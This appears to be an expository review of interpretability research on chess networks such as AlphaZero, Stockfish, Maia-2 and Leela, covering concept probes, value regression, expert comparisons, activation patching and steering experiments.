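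Since 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions. For some time it also kept its handwritten evaluation, which let researchers compare the two within one program. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) made this comparison on 100,000 positions with Stockfish 14.1. The best weighted sum of the handwritten features explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

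They also probed the network at its input and after its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read after that layer, but by very different amounts. The score for "winnable", a feature that lowers the evaluation in endings known to be hard to win, more than quadrupled, while the score for space barely changed. This matched their importance in explaining the network's evaluations, where "winnable" ranked second, after material, and space ranked near last.

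The handwritten formula for king safety matched the network poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson looked through positions in which the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. In their judgement, the formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network assessed the attack more realistically. They conclude that the network has its own, better way of evaluating king safety, rather than paying little attention to it.

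That conclusion depends on their reading of selected positions, but it fits Stockfish's gain of about 80 Elo points when it adopted a neural network. It also exposes a weakness in any list of human concepts. A probe for "king safety" tests for one programmer's formula, so a network that evaluates attacks better than the programmer did can get a low score. Experts who praise an engine's sense of king safety could be right even when that score is low.

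The list of concepts can also be too short. McGrath and colleagues point out that most of their concepts stop getting easier to read from AlphaZero's network halfway through its layers. The remaining layers may be choosing moves, or they may be computing things the researchers had no formula for.

### Positions without familiar openings

A concept such as control of the centre should apply to any chess position, even one that could never arise from the usual openings. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each side's back row so that memorised openings are useless. Experts annotated 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The researchers probed a 270-million-parameter network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search, but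 plays Chess960 much worse.

The table gives the accuracy of their most successful type of probe, which uses a direction in the activations to distinguish positions with the concept from those without it. They trained these probes on standard positions only. Guessing would score 50%.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Pawn advances on the king's side | 84.6% | 75.8% |
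| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Pawn advances on the queen's side | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than concepts. They describe it as a drop of 10–20%, although the results fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points across all three types of probe. The decline could also come from the probes. A probe trained on standard positions may rely on features that accompany a knight outpost only in standard chess, and then fail on Chess960 even if the network still represents the outpost.

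Training the probes on Chess960 positions could in principle settle this. When the researchers tried it, accuracy fell further for some concepts, such as pawn advances on the king's side, and rose slightly for others. But they had only 240 positions for a probe with over a thousand weights, so low accuracy in this test is hard to interpret.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree and argues that neural networks often have a fractured kind, made of pieces that each work reliably in a limited area. A concept that is readable 84% of the time in familiar positions and 72% of the time in unfamiliar ones fits this description better than it fits pure memorisation.

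Accuracy also depended on the layer, typically falling from 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as increasingly "alien". The fading of threats and imbalance in AlphaZero suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the network has already used the information or stored it in a more complex form. The high early scores also need careful interpretation, because the network's input includes a candidate move as well as the position. A probe for queenside pawn advances may partly be detecting that the move is a pawn advance. Probing an untrained copy of the network would help rule this out, but the study reports no such comparison.

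### Encoding a concept and using it

A network can encode a concept that has no effect on its moves. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) measured how closely encoding a concept is related to its effect on play by training versions of Stockfish's network on data that excluded a particular concept. For the bishop pair, they removed every training position in which only one player had two bishops. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the normal one, and they used the loss in Elo as the measure of the concept's importance.

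Removing from training all positions where only one side had a queen lowered performance by 32 points. Removing those with the bishop pair lowered it by 22, and removing those with the knight pair by only 10. As a control, removing positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a feature no chess player would consider important, made no clear difference.

Linear probes of the normal network were most accurate for the queen and least accurate for the five pawns. For the concepts in between, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to the concept's importance. The probes were almost equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although one mattered about twice as much as the other. Across all six concepts, probe accuracy and concept importance had a correlation of 0.69. With so few concepts, a correlation that strong would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

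When Pálsson and Björnsson replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the correlation rose slightly, to 0.73. It rose to 0.92 when they measured how much less readable the concept was in a version of the network that had never seen it. This comparison requires training a new network for every concept, which would take a lot of computation for an agent as large as AlphaZero.

They also showed that a linear probe can miss information that is certainly present. They trained a network to compress chess positions into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. As training continued, the reconstructions improved, but the linear probe became worse at reading from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. The neural probe did not have this problem.

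A different risk with more powerful probes is that they may compute the concept themselves instead of finding it in the network. McGrath and colleagues kept their probes simple for this reason. More complex probes also need more data. Pálsson and Björnsson trained theirs on a million positions. In the much smaller Chess960 study, the most complex probe was the least accurate.

Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players, shows a still clearer separation between encoding a concept and using it. It takes a player's rating as an input, so the same network can play like a beginner or a strong club player. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They then probed the network for 172 concepts, including threats to particular pieces and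 king safety.

The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. Maia-2 chose the best move in only 14% of these positions at settings below 1200, but in 89% at settings from 1800 to 1999. At the low settings, its moves often failed to account for threats that a probe could still read from its activations.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into move probabilities, using the best moves as the correct answers. At the lowest settings, Maia-2 then chose the best move in 83% of new positions. The earlier layers had not changed, so their activations must already have contained most of the information needed to find those moves. The original final layer was not necessarily the cause of the weak play, because the rating also affects the earlier layers. Maia-2 does not play at a superhuman level,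 but the experiment shows that a probe can give almost the same results for two very different ways of playing.

### What a probe adds to an expert's description

A probe can check whether a property that experts describe is available inside the agent. Sadler and Regan's study of AlphaZero's games suggested that it evaluates material imbalances differently from Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's imbalance score becomes harder to predict from the later layers of AlphaZero's network, and they count this as evidence for the difference. A probe's result is unaffected by the agent's reputation or by who won the game, unlike the judgments of the professionals who changed their minds about move 37.

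A probe can't show how much weight an agent gives a property, or whether that weight is positive or negative. The collector values material for its own sake, while the predictor uses it only to estimate who will win. Both need to track material, so a probe would find it in both. Even an agent that experts call indifferent to material might encode it perfectly but give it little weight.

Probes have also done little to explain why similar agents prefer different moves. When McGrath and colleagues repeated their probing on a second AlphaZero run, concepts developed in much the same way as in the first. Yet their runs differed in which of two replies to the Ruy Lopez they preferred. Such preferences may come from how a network turns concepts into moves, or from some detail of the position that the probes did not test for.

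Since style is a pattern in moves, a more direct approach is to measure how an agent's preferred moves change a concept's score. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) does this for the moves that each layer of a chess network favours, using Stockfish 8's formulas to calculate the scores. Suppose a layer gives a probability of 0.8 to a move that raises the mobility score by 0.5, and 0.2 to a move that lowers it by 0.5. The expected change is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the layer favours mobility in that position. An average over many positions could confirm an expert's claim that a program favours active pieces. But it would not show that the program chooses those moves because they increase mobility. Testing that requires changing the network's internal state and seeing whether its moves change too.

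## Comparing expert descriptions with AlphaZero's value estimates

A probe can show that AlphaZero's network represents king safety, but not how much a safe king improves the network's evaluation of a position. To measure that, McGrath and colleagues used concepts to predict the network's value estimate at many stages of training. Before Kramnik had seen their other results, they also asked him to describe how AlphaZero's play differed between four of those stages. His answers can therefore be compared with what raised the network's evaluations at the time.

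### Predicting the value estimate from concepts

The prediction has this form:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a concept's score in the position, each w is that concept's weight, and b is a constant. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and +1, the range of the value estimate v. The researchers chose the weights that brought v̂ closest to v on average over 100,000 positions.

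They used six concepts from Stockfish 8: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. Stockfish scores these on different scales, so they divided each score by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the score varies between positions. Each weight is then how much the sum inside tanh changes when its concept rises by one standard deviation and the other five stay the same.

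Suppose, with invented numbers, that material has a weight of 0.6 and king safety a weight of 0.3. If a player gives up one unit of material and gains 1.5 units of king safety relative to the opponent, the weighted sum changes by −0.6 + 0.45 = −0.15, so the sacrifice looks slightly bad. If the weight on king safety were 0.5, the change would be +0.15 and the sacrifice would look slightly good. An agent with the second set of weights would tend to sacrifice more often, so the weights can roughly measure one part of style.

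In a network with random parameters, no concept had a weight clearly different from zero. Material and space were the first to gain a clear weight, after 2,000 training steps. Material's weight became substantial from about 16,000 steps, and McGrath and colleagues think the network learned most of material's importance between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. King safety, mobility and threats had no clear weight until after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially only from about 32,000. Imbalance briefly gained a little weight, then lost it.

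In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers describes the weight of material as levelling off and then falling later in training, while mobility and king safety became more important. This only compares AlphaZero with its earlier self, so it does not confirm the claim that AlphaZero values material less than other players do. To test that claim, researchers would have to fit the same formula to another engine's evaluations of the same positions.

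### What the pieces are worth

McGrath and colleagues also fitted the formula using only the difference between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They divided every weight by the pawn's, so a pawn was worth 1. After 128,000 steps, the other values had settled close to the conventional ones.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, had already calculated piece values in a similar way but from the results of games. They fitted a tanh formula to 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move. They did the same for versions they had trained on altered rule sets, including two that give pawns more freedom.

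| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess, conventional values | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Standard chess, AlphaZero's games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Torpedo (pawns can always advance two squares) | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways (pawns can also move sideways) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating these values as a gold standard, partly because AlphaZero's games are less diverse than human ones.

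Piece values derived from game results measure how much each piece helps AlphaZero win against itself, while those derived from the network's value estimates measure how much each piece raises the predicted result. If the network overrated knights, for example, they would have a higher value in the second set than in the first. Both methods gave roughly conventional values, so there is no sign that the network greatly overrates or underrates any piece.

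The altered rules also support the objective account of style, because AlphaZero's habits changed with what wins. The reward was the same under every set of rules, but more mobile pawns made the other pieces worth fewer pawns. In Pawn-sideways chess, where a knight or bishop is worth about two pawns, Tomašev and colleagues noticed that AlphaZero often exchanged one for two pawns. That is roughly an even trade under those rules, though a spectator used to standard chess might call it careless.

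Neither set of piece values can show whether AlphaZero is indifferent to material, because both are divided by the pawn's weight, which leaves only the ratios between pieces. An agent that gave every piece half the usual weight would have the same ratios but sacrifice material much more readily.

An agent can also value a piece highly on average and still give it up unnecessarily. In another variant, which lets players capture their own pieces, the queen's estimated value was 9.42 pawns, but about 1% of AlphaZero's self-captures were of its own queen. Tomašev and colleagues say these captures were mostly unnecessary and came in winning positions, and that AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly. The captures resemble the slack moves of Go programs in won games. The tanh formula reproduces this effect because a fall of 0.6 in the sum inside tanh lowers the estimate by 0.54 when the sum starts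 at 0.6, but by only 0.025 when it starts at 2.6.

### What Kramnik saw

Kramnik compared four versions of AlphaZero from one training run, taken after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. Each version played 100 games against the next, and he studied the games from all three pairings. The table lists his main observations beside the weights.

| Training steps | Later version's results | Main difference, according to Kramnik | Change in the weights |
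|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | 100 wins | Understanding of material | Material gains substantial weight |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | King safety in imbalanced positions | King safety, mobility and threats start to grow substantially |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52 wins, 8 losses, the rest drawn | Judging which attacks will succeed | The weights keep changing, but none measures this skill |

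The first row is the closest match. Kramnik thought the earliest version had "a crude understanding of material value", which led it into bad exchanges, while the next version had a solid grasp of it. Material value was also the concept gaining weight in AlphaZero's value estimates at that time.

In the second pairing, he said the earlier version could underestimate its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimate its own attacks. He also found the later version somewhat stronger in every respect. The weight on king safety was rising, but so were the weights on mobility and threats, which he did not name as the main difference. An attack on a king usually involves active pieces and threats, so his description could cover all three concepts, which makes a match with the weights more likely and therefore less informative.

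The third row is hard to compare because the formula cannot represent better judgement of individual attacks. The 64,000-step version sometimes sacrificed material for an attack, and the 128,000-step version accepted the material, defended well and won with it. Kramnik attributed this to the later version's much deeper understanding of which attacks work. A larger weight on king safety would instead make AlphaZero value all attacks more highly, including those that fail.

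Someone guessing at random would match the first two rows, as he did, about one time in twelve. If they picked one of the six concepts at random for each pairing, they would name material first one time in six, and then name one of the three growing concepts half the time.

But Kramnik knows how people learn chess, and he could have given much the same answers without seeing any games. Material is one of the first things beginners learn, and ChessBase (2021), reporting on the study, called AlphaZero's progress from counting pieces to subtler concepts surprisingly human-like. A useful control would be to ask other grandmasters to guess the order from the amount of training alone. If they did as well as Kramnik, his success would be little evidence of what an expert can see in the games.

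AlphaZero's openings provide some evidence that doesn't depend on Kramnik. Black has four popular replies to White's advance of the king's pawn by two squares. At the start of training, the policy gave these replies 20% of the probability, as expected for four moves out of twenty. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, their share rose to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed to learn the value of material and mobility before it could recognise good openings. The timing fits this explanation, but nearly everything about AlphaZero was improving in that period, so we can't conclude from it that one change caused the other.

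### Did tactics come before positional skill?

Kramnik remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactical skills before positional ones. Tactics are short sequences of forcing moves, such as captures and checks, while positional play means building lasting advantages, such as a sound pawn structure.

To test this, the researchers had different versions of AlphaZero play each other from two sets of openings. According to Doggers, the tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, and the positional set included the Berlin Defence and the Queen's Gambit Declined. If Kramnik was right, early training should have improved results more in the tactical openings.

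Doggers reports that these games gave circumstantial evidence for the remark, and that the researchers thought the order in which AlphaZero acquires skills needed further study. Even a clear advantage in the tactical openings would not show that AlphaZero learned tactics first, because both skills could have improved together, with tactics improving a little faster.

When Kramnik compared the last two versions, he saw less difference in positional and endgame play than in attack and defence. If positional skill did catch up, it probably did so after 128,000 steps.

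The openings could also produce a difference. Tomašev and colleagues describe AlphaZero's main line in the Berlin Defence as leading to drawish positions. When more games are drawn, the stronger player's score is closer to 50%, so the same improvement in skill produces a smaller gain in Elo. Players also need both kinds of skill in every opening, since a tactic can decide even a quiet Berlin endgame.

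### Why the agreement says little about style

Kramnik compared versions of very different strength. A result of 79 wins, 20 draws and a loss corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points, and the 100–0 result implies an even larger one. Most of what he described was the weaker version making mistakes, such as bad exchanges and unsound attacks, in positions the stronger one understood, rather than choosing among reasonable moves. His assessment is therefore better evidence that an expert can see what a network has not yet learned than what a fully trained network prefers.

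He was also the only expert. Other grandmasters might have described the same games differently, just as the players in the Bologna survey often disagreed about the styles of famous grandmasters.

The weights are also hard to interpret because concepts tend to occur together in real games. A player with an extra queen, for example, usually has more mobility and makes more threats. If material and mobility always rose and fell together, weights of 0.6 and 0 would produce the same predictions as weights of 0.3 and 0.3, so the calculation could not determine which was right. Real correlations are weaker, but part of the later decline in material's weight could still reflect the weight being split differently between related concepts, rather than a change in how much material contributes to the network's value estimates.

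A weighted sum also assumes that a concept matters equally in every position, apart from the flattening effect of tanh. Silver and colleagues interpreted AlphaZero's sacrifices as a sign that its evaluation depends on context, which the formula can't represent. For example, a knight might matter less when the enemy king is exposed. One simple test would be to add a term that multiplies material by king safety. A large weight on that term would mean that AlphaZero's estimate of a piece's worth depends on how safe the kings are.

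Another mismatch is that Kramnik judged games played with search, whereas the weights describe the network alone. Search can correct a bad value estimate before it affects a move. It also uses the policy, which the weights leave out. For example, different training runs preferred two different replies to the Ruy Lopez, and that difference might never appear in such weights.

Finally, Kramnik and the formula both relied on human concepts, which were not always defined the same way. Kramnik's "king safety" included a judgement about whether an attack would work, while Stockfish's is a fixed calculation. Either could miss something that players have no name for. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seems to find some patterns meaningful that "make little sense for humans". McGrath and colleagues also searched the network for patterns without specifying concepts in advance, and could not explain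 most of those they found in its later layers.

### A test with equally strong agents

A better test of style would compare fully trained agents that play equally well but evaluate positions differently. The team of AlphaZero players that Zahavy and colleagues trained to differ from one another would be natural candidates. Researchers could match two players by giving the weaker one slightly more search until each scored about half the points. The increase would have to be small, because more search reduces the policy's influence and so could change the player's style.

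Before any expert saw a game, the researchers would measure how much weight each agent gives to features such as king safety and material. The agents play with search, so the researchers could fit the formula to the values that the search produces, using the same positions for both agents. They would then publish a prediction for each pair, such as "agent A gives king safety more weight relative to material than agent B does".

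Several experts would separately study unlabelled games from each pair and say which agent gave more weight to king safety. With 20 independent pairs, an expert who was guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A few extra pairs should consist of the same agent twice, without the experts being told. If experts confidently described differences within those pairs, they would be mistaking random variation for style.

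The researchers should also count relevant moves, such as sacrifices near the enemy king, in a separate sample of games. If the experts' answers matched both the counts and the weights, the style they saw would probably be connected to the agents' evaluations. If the answers matched the counts but not the weights, the experts would be seeing a real habit, which might come from the policy or from a feature of the evaluation that the formula missed. If the answers matched neither and the experts also disagreed with one another, that would be evidence of projection.

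## Changing a network's internal state to see what drives its moves

Even a perfect match between experts' answers and an agent's measured weights would only be a correlation. Maia-2's blunders showed that a network can encode a threat that hardly affects its moves. To test whether a concept drives a choice, researchers change the part of the network that seems to encode it and see whether the choice changes.

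Most of this work has used Leela Chess Zero, whose networks anyone can download and alter. In this section, "Leela" means the policy network playing without search, unless the text mentions the full engine.

### Patching, ablation and steering

The Leela network that most of these studies used is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in fifteen layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information between squares. Each head has a weight for every pair of squares, which controls how much one square receives from the other. At the end, the network scores each move using only the lists for the move's starting and landing squares.

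Because of this layout, researchers can alter the network's information about one square at one stage of its calculation. They do this in three main ways. Ablation removes the effect of an activation or attention weight, usually by setting it to zero. Steering adds the same vector to the activations in every position, to move them towards or away from a concept. Activation patching replaces activations with those from a slightly different position.

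Patching takes three runs of the network. Suppose Leela finds a winning sacrifice that would fail if one pawn were missing. The researchers run the network on the original position, then on the position without the pawn. In the third run, they use the original position again but overwrite the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the second run. If the network now gives the sacrifice a much lower probability, Leela's original choice depended on information in the numbers that were overwritten.

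Researchers usually measure the effect of an intervention in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0. If an intervention lowers the log odds by 1.5, the probability falls to 18%.

### Does Leela represent future moves?

When commentators say that a program gives up a knight in order to mate with a rook, they imply that the later rook move influenced its choice of the knight move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this on the chess network Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

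For each puzzle, the researchers looked for a small alteration, such as adding or removing a piece, that changed Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then patched Leela's activations one square at a time. In the knight puzzle, the altered square mattered most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. So Leela's choice of the knight move depended on its information about h4, where the rook would land two moves later, counting Black's reply.

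The same pattern held across the puzzles. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's next move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

The attention head L12H12 often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Zeroing the single attention weight that links those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. When Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from using the piece's future square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe identified the future square 92% of the time, compared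 with 15% in an untrained network.

These results support some of what commentators say about plans, at least in tactical puzzles. They are less informative about ordinary positions, because the selection favoured puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere.

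*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer sequences. Patching the square of the player's third move affected the first move in most kinds of puzzle. A probe for the player's fourth move still did better than one on an untrained network, but its accuracy was low. This seems to be near the limit of how far ahead Leela can look without search.

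Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela had no clear preference between two good first moves. Disrupting its internal representation of one move's continuation often made it favour the other move, as expected if it compares moves partly by where they lead. The head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if checkmate followed, while another head was more active in puzzles without checkmate. When all the moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz concluded that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

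The essay *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* argues for pattern matching. Leela could have learned a pattern that includes the enemy king, the knight's landing square and an open route for the rook to h4. Patching h4 would then disrupt the pattern, even if Leela had no general procedure for working out what happens next.

The essay tests this on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. Leela found that move in just over half of them. If it had identified why the move won, it should have estimated a high chance of winning. But its estimate averaged only about 40% in the checkmate problems it solved and 30% in those it failed. It also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, unlike a human player who calculates each line.

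A member of Jenner's team replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move by luck. The 2024 study had tried to prevent this by removing puzzles that the weaker network could solve. But the same researcher thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. Both sides therefore agree that Leela holds and uses information about some future moves, and that much of its play probably comes from stored patterns.

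### Winning moves that the final layer rejects

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied what happens to such solutions on their way to the output. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This shows which move Leela would play if it stopped at that layer.

In one puzzle, Leela's preferred move changed through the layers from a queen move to captures, then to a check that loses the queen, then to a quiet rook move. It then settled on the winning knight sacrifice, with a final probability of 88%. A commentator who saw each layer's choice separately might have described several players with different styles. In a tournament between the layers, the input alone had an Elo rating of 351, the second-to-last layer 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

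In other puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, but the final layer ranked a different move first. The researchers collected 8,648 of these positions, which they call forgotten puzzles. They used Jenner's criteria for difficulty and also required the full network to give each later winning move a probability above 50% once the earlier ones had been played. In these positions, Leela could therefore continue correctly after the sacrifice, but it did not choose the sacrifice itself.

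The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and its first move was a check in 77%. In 68% of cases, Leela's final choice was a quiet move, neither a capture nor a check. Almost half the solutions ended in checkmate, and about half of those took only two moves.

Because the fifteen layers often disagree, some will pick the right move by chance. But in 44% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. The researchers also repeated Jenner's patching and found signs of look-ahead in 86% of the puzzles they could test.

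The next test used the 2,068 puzzles that showed such signs and in which the network ranked the right move first at the second-to-last layer. Removing the single look-ahead weight in L12H12 displaced the right move in 30% of them, compared with 10% for removing all the head's other weights. The information may also reach the first move's square by other routes, so 30% is a minimum. The result is good evidence that look-ahead produced some of the rejected solutions, but we can't assume it produced all 8,648.

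### Measuring and reversing a preference for safety

To find out what the late layers prefer, the researchers calculated each layer's preference for a concept as the expected change in its Stockfish 8 score, as in the earlier mobility example. For a concept c in position s, this is

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and s_m is the position after that move.

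The preference can change sign between layers. In an invented example, the only two moves are a sacrifice that lowers the player's king safety by 0.3 and a quiet move that raises it by 0.2. The preference for king safety is −0.15 at a middle layer that gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.7, and +0.10 at the final layer, where that probability is 0.2.

On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. These were ordinary game positions, so the shift towards safety is not limited to puzzles. But it could be a side effect of stronger play, since weak players often make threats that achieve nothing.

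Steering tests whether this preference causes Leela to reject winning moves. For each concept, the researchers calculated which small change in a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's preference for it. They averaged this direction over the 10,000 positions and all 64 squares. They then altered the activations h at every square to

h′ = h + α · n · v

where v is the average direction, scaled to length 1, n is the typical length of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α steers Leela away from the concept.

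The best result came from making Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats, at the second-to-last layer with α at −0.5. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised Leela's solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The researchers then applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that also appeared in the general set, and Leela solved 71.7% of them. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

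This shows that the direction changes something the final choice depends on. It is less certain that "caution" is the right name for it. With the same setting, Leela also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the setting must do more than stop the final layer from rejecting good moves. It may simply make Leela favour captures and checks, which are the answer to most puzzles.

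The researchers tested this by measuring how well each of 31 concepts distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles. But steering with the opponent's threats worked much better than this relationship predicted. Steering with the player's own king safety worked only slightly better than predicted, so there is less reason to think that concern for the king in particular explains the rejected moves.

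Steering towards attack near the start of the network worked almost as well. The researchers measured the winning move's probability after each layer and found that about three quarters of the improvement still came from the final layer. The early steering seems to have worked mainly by making the final layer suppress the move less, rather than by helping Leela find it.

### At odds with the training objective and the value estimate

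The researchers checked whether training rewards safe moves in such positions, since Leela's choices would then reflect its objective. In training, the policy learns to match how a search distributes its visits among moves, so they ran that search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have learned to play the sacrifice.

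The final layer also made the policy worse by the standard used in training. The second-to-last layer's probabilities were closer to the search's visits than the final layer's were in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7% of the puzzles that Leela solved. So the final layer's adjustments behave like a learned prior. They usually help, but they go wrong in a particular kind of position that was probably absent from Leela's training.

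Leela's value estimate also supports the sacrifice, but only after the move is played. The researchers had Leela evaluate the positions after the winning move and after the move it preferred. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the player's chances higher after the winning move. Its average estimate of the chance of winning after that move was 76%.

Before the move, however, the value estimate gave the player on average a 22% chance of winning, a 42% chance of a draw and a 36% chance of losing. Both of Leela's outputs miss the win in the original position, and the value estimate reflects it only once the sacrifice is on the board. Leela therefore doesn't evaluate a position as won and then fail to play the winning move.

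If we assume that Leela will follow its own policy, we can estimate its winning chances by averaging the chances after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This gives 23%, almost the same as Leela's low direct estimate. The winning move, a sacrifice, contributes more than half of this average, although its average probability is only 17%. The average would be higher if the policy gave the sacrifice a higher probability. A low evaluation of such a position may therefore partly reflect the low probability that Leela's policy gives to attacking moves.

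The evidence fits the preference account of style better than the objective account. The sacrifice serves the objective, Leela's evaluation of the result supports it, and steering the network against a safety concept often restores it. But the final layer also adds about 600 Elo points to the network's strength, so it must do more than make the network cautious.

### How search changes the picture

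The researchers then ran the full engine with different amounts of search, measured in positions examined. They also tested a version whose policy came from the second-to-last layer. The table shows how often each played the winning first move.

| Positions examined | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, second-to-last layer | Solved puzzles, second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
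| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

With its normal policy, the engine was right on almost all of the puzzles that Leela already solved. On the forgotten puzzles, it needed some search to overcome the policy's first choice, but it missed fewer than 1% after searching 2,048 positions. A bias in the policy should produce this pattern.

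An expert watching the full engine could therefore see bold sacrifices even though its policy often rejects them. A description of the engine's style may not fit the network inside it, so a finding that the network is cautious doesn't refute experts who call the engine aggressive.

Some of the caution could remain after search in quieter positions. In these puzzles, one move is far better than the others, but the policy has more influence when a sharp move and a safe move are almost equally good, as with AlphaZero's two replies to the Ruy Lopez. To test this, researchers could steer the engine in such positions and count how often it chooses the sharper move.

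They would also need to test more networks. Several other Leela networks find solutions in earlier layers and then lose them, but the steering experiments used only one network. The concepts come from Stockfish's formulas, which may not match what Leela uses to judge danger. Puzzles are designed to have surprising answers, so a gain on puzzles doesn't show that a bolder Leela would win more games.

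### Finding features without a list of concepts

Steering towards a Stockfish concept assumes that people already know which concepts to look for. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by finding patterns in Leela's own activity. The researchers trained simpler substitutes for the components of a newer Leela network. Each substitute had to reproduce a component's output by combining only a few patterns, which the researchers call features, from a large collection.

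The researchers interpreted a feature by looking at the squares where it was most active. Three chess players rated the consistency of such squares from 1 to 5. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

The researchers also wrote rules to check some of their interpretations. One feature was active on every enemy knight and nowhere else. Another seemed to mark squares where the enemy queen threatened immediate checkmate. The rule for this second feature held in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where the rule held. The feature may represent a narrower kind of threat than the description suggests.

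Such checks show only that a feature correlates with something on the board. To test whether Leela uses its features, Lin and colleagues altered them in a position where White can give checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a different queen capture.

Black has a rook nearby that does not defend h7. A feature marking the squares that this rook defends was active on a neighbouring square. When the researchers copied the feature's activity onto h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. This is good evidence that Leela used the feature to judge whether the capture would work.

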